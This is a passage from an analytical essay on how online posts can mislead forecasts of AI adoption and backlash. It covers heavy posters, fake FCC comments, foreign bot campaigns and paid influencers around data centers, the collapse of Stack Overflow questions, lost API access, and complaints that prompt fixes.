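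The winners' promises are a more specific signal than the losses. Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, have called for a pause on data-center construction. Maine is more interesting to a forecaster because its legislature has already passed a pause, and the governor who vetoed it is leaving office.

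## Who posts, who organizes the posting, and how platforms change

In a tally of online posts, someone who posts 70 times a month counts 70 times, while each person who voted on a data-center measure in November 2026 counted once. Some posts also come from paid promoters or fake accounts. Platforms gain and lose users, so a tally can cover different people from one year to the next.

### A few people write most of the posts

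The Pew Research Center (2019) linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10% of users wrote 80% of the tweets. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* reports a similar analysis of 917 public accounts in the summer of 2021. The most active quarter of users produced 97% of the tweets. The median user in that group tweeted 65 times a month, while the median for everyone else was zero. About half of the active group's posts were retweets and only 14% were original, so a count of tweets can include one person's complaint many times.

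This concentration distorts the result only if heavy posters think differently from other people, and in 2019 Pew found only modest differences in many attitudes. The main demographic difference in the later study was age, with 44% of high-volume tweeters under 30, compared with 20% of the rest. If users aged 30 and over answered like the 40-and-over group in the ABC News poll, this age gap would make heavy posters only about three points more likely to call AI bad for society. Motive could matter more, since 77% of high-volume tweeters said they used Twitter to express their opinions, compared with 29% of the others.

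A few accounts can also make a platform seem more hostile than its users are. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* that social media makes extreme views look normal because the people who hold them post so much. According to *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, Knowt's study notes on the paper, 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content.

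Readers can also overestimate the outrage behind a post. William Brady asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote their posts, then asked other people to judge the same posts. The readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, such misjudgments also led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups. Forecasters who gauge public anger by scrolling through posts may make the same mistake, and so may people who label posts to train a classifier.

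The method of counting can matter a lot. Suppose 100 people post about AI in a month and, as in Pew's first study, the most active 10 write 80% of the posts.

| Group | Users | Posts per user | Critical users | Critical posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 10 | 72 | 7 | 504 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | – | 43 | 576 of 900 |

Critics write 64% of the posts but make up 43% of the users, so the apparent majority against AI disappears when each user counts equally. A researcher can count this way by dividing each post's weight by the number of posts its author wrote. A heavy poster's post then counts for 1/72 and a light poster's for 1/2.

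Counting by post also makes the numbers jumpier than the sample size suggests. If one heavy critic changes sides, the critical share of posts drops by eight points, while the critical share of users drops by one. A standard formula gives the number of equally active users who would provide the same precision:

effective number of users = (total posts)² / (sum of each user's posts, squared)

The effective sample size here is 900² / (10 × 72² + 90 × 2²), or about 16. That gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, compared with roughly three for 900 independent opinions.

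How to weight posts depends on the outcome being forecast. Adoption depends on what large numbers of people do, so each user should count equally. For backlash, frequent posters may deserve more weight, because a resident who posts about a planned data center every day may be a better sign of an organized campaign than 50 who mention it once. Neither method includes people who never post. In Pew's 2021 study, more than a third of users wrote nothing or almost nothing in a typical month.

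### Fake comments and paid posts

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York attorney general later found nearly 18 million of them were fake. The total was therefore about five times the number of genuine comments.

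A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million fake comments in favor of repealing net neutrality rules, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The companies paid marketing firms more than $4 million, or about 50 cents per comment, but investigators found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

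The comments were a poor guide to what the FCC would do. Its chairman's open support for repeal was a much better signal. The attorney general's report came out four years too late to help a forecaster. Researchers can remove copied comments without waiting for such a report, but this is less effective than it used to be because a language model can now cheaply write millions of different ones.

Fake surges weaken a signal even when they are equally common in places that act and places that don't. In the earlier example of 50 states, complaints surged before 60% of new restrictions and in 20% of the states that enacted nothing, for a likelihood ratio of 3. If organizers also created surges in a random quarter of the states, those percentages would become 70% and 40%, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.75. A surge would then raise a 10% chance of a restriction to 16% instead of 25%.

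#### Foreign accounts and data centers

Investigators have documented foreign posts against American data centers but have not found that they had a large effect. In August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that only 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a manipulative way. The announcement came from a company whose owner, Elon Musk, has a large financial interest in data centers.

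Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the posts using an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to Stan (2026) in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. Searching for one hashtag may have missed some of the 200 accounts. But X's announcement had 3.2 million views, which means far more people learned of the campaign from X than from the posts Linvill found.

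The dates also make it unlikely that the bots caused the opposition. In University of Pennsylvania surveys cited by Walker, the share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in early August, after these posts had appeared.

In June, OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers while posing as Americans, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaign doesn't appear to have been effective.

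The security company Alethea published a broader analysis of Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity. Richards (2026) objects in an opinion piece, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, that nearly all of Alethea's examples are translations or reposts of work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact.

Dismissing real opposition as foreign can be as large an error as counting bots as real opponents. After hundreds of people protested against a planned data center in Box Elder County, Utah, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were working for China. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit. A forecaster who believed him would have ignored real local opposition.

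#### Paid influencers

The largest documented campaign of paid posts about AI mostly favored the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) describes more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles about AI, mostly without disclosing it. Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. Model Republic, a site linked to the watchdog group The Midas Project, identified the influencers through shared tracking links. It traced the links to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays per click or other action. The firm declined to comment.

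These posts would inflate a sentiment index and make it harder to interpret. One of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke", and a classifier would probably score such posts as negative toward AI companies. But their sponsors were generally pushing against regulation, so a forecaster who counted the posts as skepticism would mistake paid opposition to new rules for pressure to adopt them.

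Analysts can limit the influence of account farms by leaving out new accounts, merging near-identical posts, and grouping posts that share a tracking link. These precautions work better than counting each user once, which does little against a farm of 200,000 accounts. The most reliable check is to compare posts with things that are hard to fake, such as random-sample polls, attendance at hearings and votes.

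### A forum emptied by the technology it discusses

Stack Overflow was long one of the best places to see what problems programmers run into, until many of them began asking AI instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much of the decline in posting ChatGPT caused. They compared the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less: two mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics, and a Russian and a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in those countries.

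Posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. One study put the drop at about 25% relative to comparison sites, which its researchers consider a minimum because some people on those sites also used ChatGPT. A second study, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, put the fall in questions at 28% by May 2023.

The decline since then has been far larger. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article, gives these counts from Stack Overflow's public database:

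| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't be the only cause of the decline. Many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions and its harsh treatment of beginners. PPC Land points out that the count also leaves out reading, answers and edits. Stack Overflow has responded to reports that it is dead by saying that developers now ask more advanced questions and visit to check answers from AI (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

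For a forecaster, this means complaints on Stack Overflow could disappear because AI had succeeded. If 5% of questions were about faults in AI tools, there would have been about 5,500 such questions in November 2022, with random variation of roughly 3% either way. In September 2026 there would be 48, with variation of about 28%, so the forecaster couldn't distinguish even a real 20% rise from chance.

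The mix of questions also changed. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which the most common questions declined the most in number, and novel ones reached 40.9% of posts seven months after ChatGPT's release. People who still ask on the site are therefore more likely to have a problem that AI couldn't solve, so the share of posts reporting an AI failure could rise even as the tools improve.

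Researchers disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be right because the first study covered only the six months after ChatGPT's release and measured experience by the number of earlier posts rather than by reputation. If the experts have left, the forum has lost the practitioners whose criticism would be most informative.

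Responses to the site's annual survey have fallen to about a third of the 89,184 it received in 2023, a much smaller drop than in the number of questions posted on the site.

The fall in questions may be a useful signal of adoption because it reflects what programmers do. Questions dropped by 77% during 2025, while trust in AI was falling and use was rising. But the signal has little use left, because a count of 969 questions a month can't fall much further.

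Stack Overflow's question counts for past months can also change. In August 2026, PPC Land reported 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, figures repeated in Relevant Audience's *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026*. By late October, the same database showed 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July. Later deletions could explain the lower July figure but not the higher June one. Anyone testing a forecast should save a dated copy of the data.

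### Losing access to the data

Researchers have also lost much of their access to other platforms. In early 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, which outside programs use to collect posts. That May, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that many researchers relied on, and in July it began charging heavy users of its API. Large studies are still possible, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues' work on Reddit shows, but it is harder to extend an old data series with the same coverage.

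Restrictions also make fake posting harder to check. X did not name any of the 200 accounts, and Linvill could look for them only because Clemson keeps data from suspended X accounts. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) argues that the US has dismantled much of its capacity for this work, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta has a personal stake because she helped run one of the research programs that critics attacked, but the center's closure is documented.

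Users also move between platforms. Many left Twitter after Musk bought it in October 2022, and Bluesky gained millions of users around the 2024 US presidential election. If a platform has 1,000 users, half of them critical of AI, and 200 leave, including 150 critics, the share of critics among those who remain drops from 50% to 44% even though nobody has changed their mind. The share of critics may rise on the platform they join.

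The best way to tell a change in opinion from a change in who is posting is to follow the same people over time, ideally on every platform they use. If that isn't possible, a researcher can run the old and new methods side by side for several months and measure the gap between them. If the old and new series don't overlap, the researcher can't tell the two kinds of change apart.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

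Complaints can also change the outcome they are supposed to predict. After users objected to losing GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. If some of those customers would otherwise have canceled, the complaints were an accurate warning, but a forecaster who checked cancellations a month later might have recorded them as a false alarm.

Suppose complaints surge about 100 products. The companies fix 40 of them, and 5% of those lose users anyway. Of the 60 that nobody fixes, 30% lose users. The overall chance is

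chance of losing users = 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.20

Suppose complaints surge about 100 products, and companies fix 40 of them. Two of the fixed products lose users, as do 18 of the other 60, or 30%. The remaining 80 surges look like false alarms. But if the fixed products would otherwise have lost users at the same 30% rate, 12 of them would have done so instead of two, so ten of the apparent false alarms were correct warnings that companies acted on. If 10% of products without a surge lose users, products with a surge appear twice as likely to lose users, when they would be three times as likely if companies did nothing.

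A forecaster can't simply discard the fixed products and study the rest, because companies choose what to fix. They may act first where they expect to lose the most customers, which would leave the unfixed products with complaints that drive fewer customers away. They may also choose the easiest repairs. The calculation above assumes that fixed and unfixed products started with the same risk, which someone would have to check.

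The same problem affects forecasts of backlash and regulation. If a developer withdraws a data-center proposal after complaints, the county no longer has a reason to ban it. A forecaster who relied on those complaints could be right that the backlash would succeed but wrong that it would lead to a law. Governor Hochul's pause in New York could have a similar effect if it weakens the case for the legislature's stricter bill. Shortly before the midterm elections, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs had also changed tactics in response to bipartisan backlash.

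One solution is to ask in advance whether the company or government will respond by a set date, and what will happen if it doesn't. If it responds, the forecaster scores the first answer and cancels the second. Someone who needs a single probability, such as an investor, can combine the answers with the formula above.

The forecaster has to define beforehand what counts as a response, such as a restored product, a withdrawn permit application or a signed order. Otherwise, the forecaster could excuse every failed prediction by saying "they must have listened". AI companies release updates constantly, so there will nearly always be some change to cite as evidence.

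Differences in how quickly governments can act offer another way to test whether early laws defuse opposition. The Texas legislature, for instance, holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a wave of complaints in an even-numbered year usually can't lead to a new statute until the following year. Researchers could compare local backlash after similar waves in states with and without a legislature in session. If early laws defuse opposition, protests and local bans should be more common where lawmakers couldn't respond. Governors and agencies can still act between sessions, as Governor Abbott did in 2026, so the comparison would have to account for their orders too.
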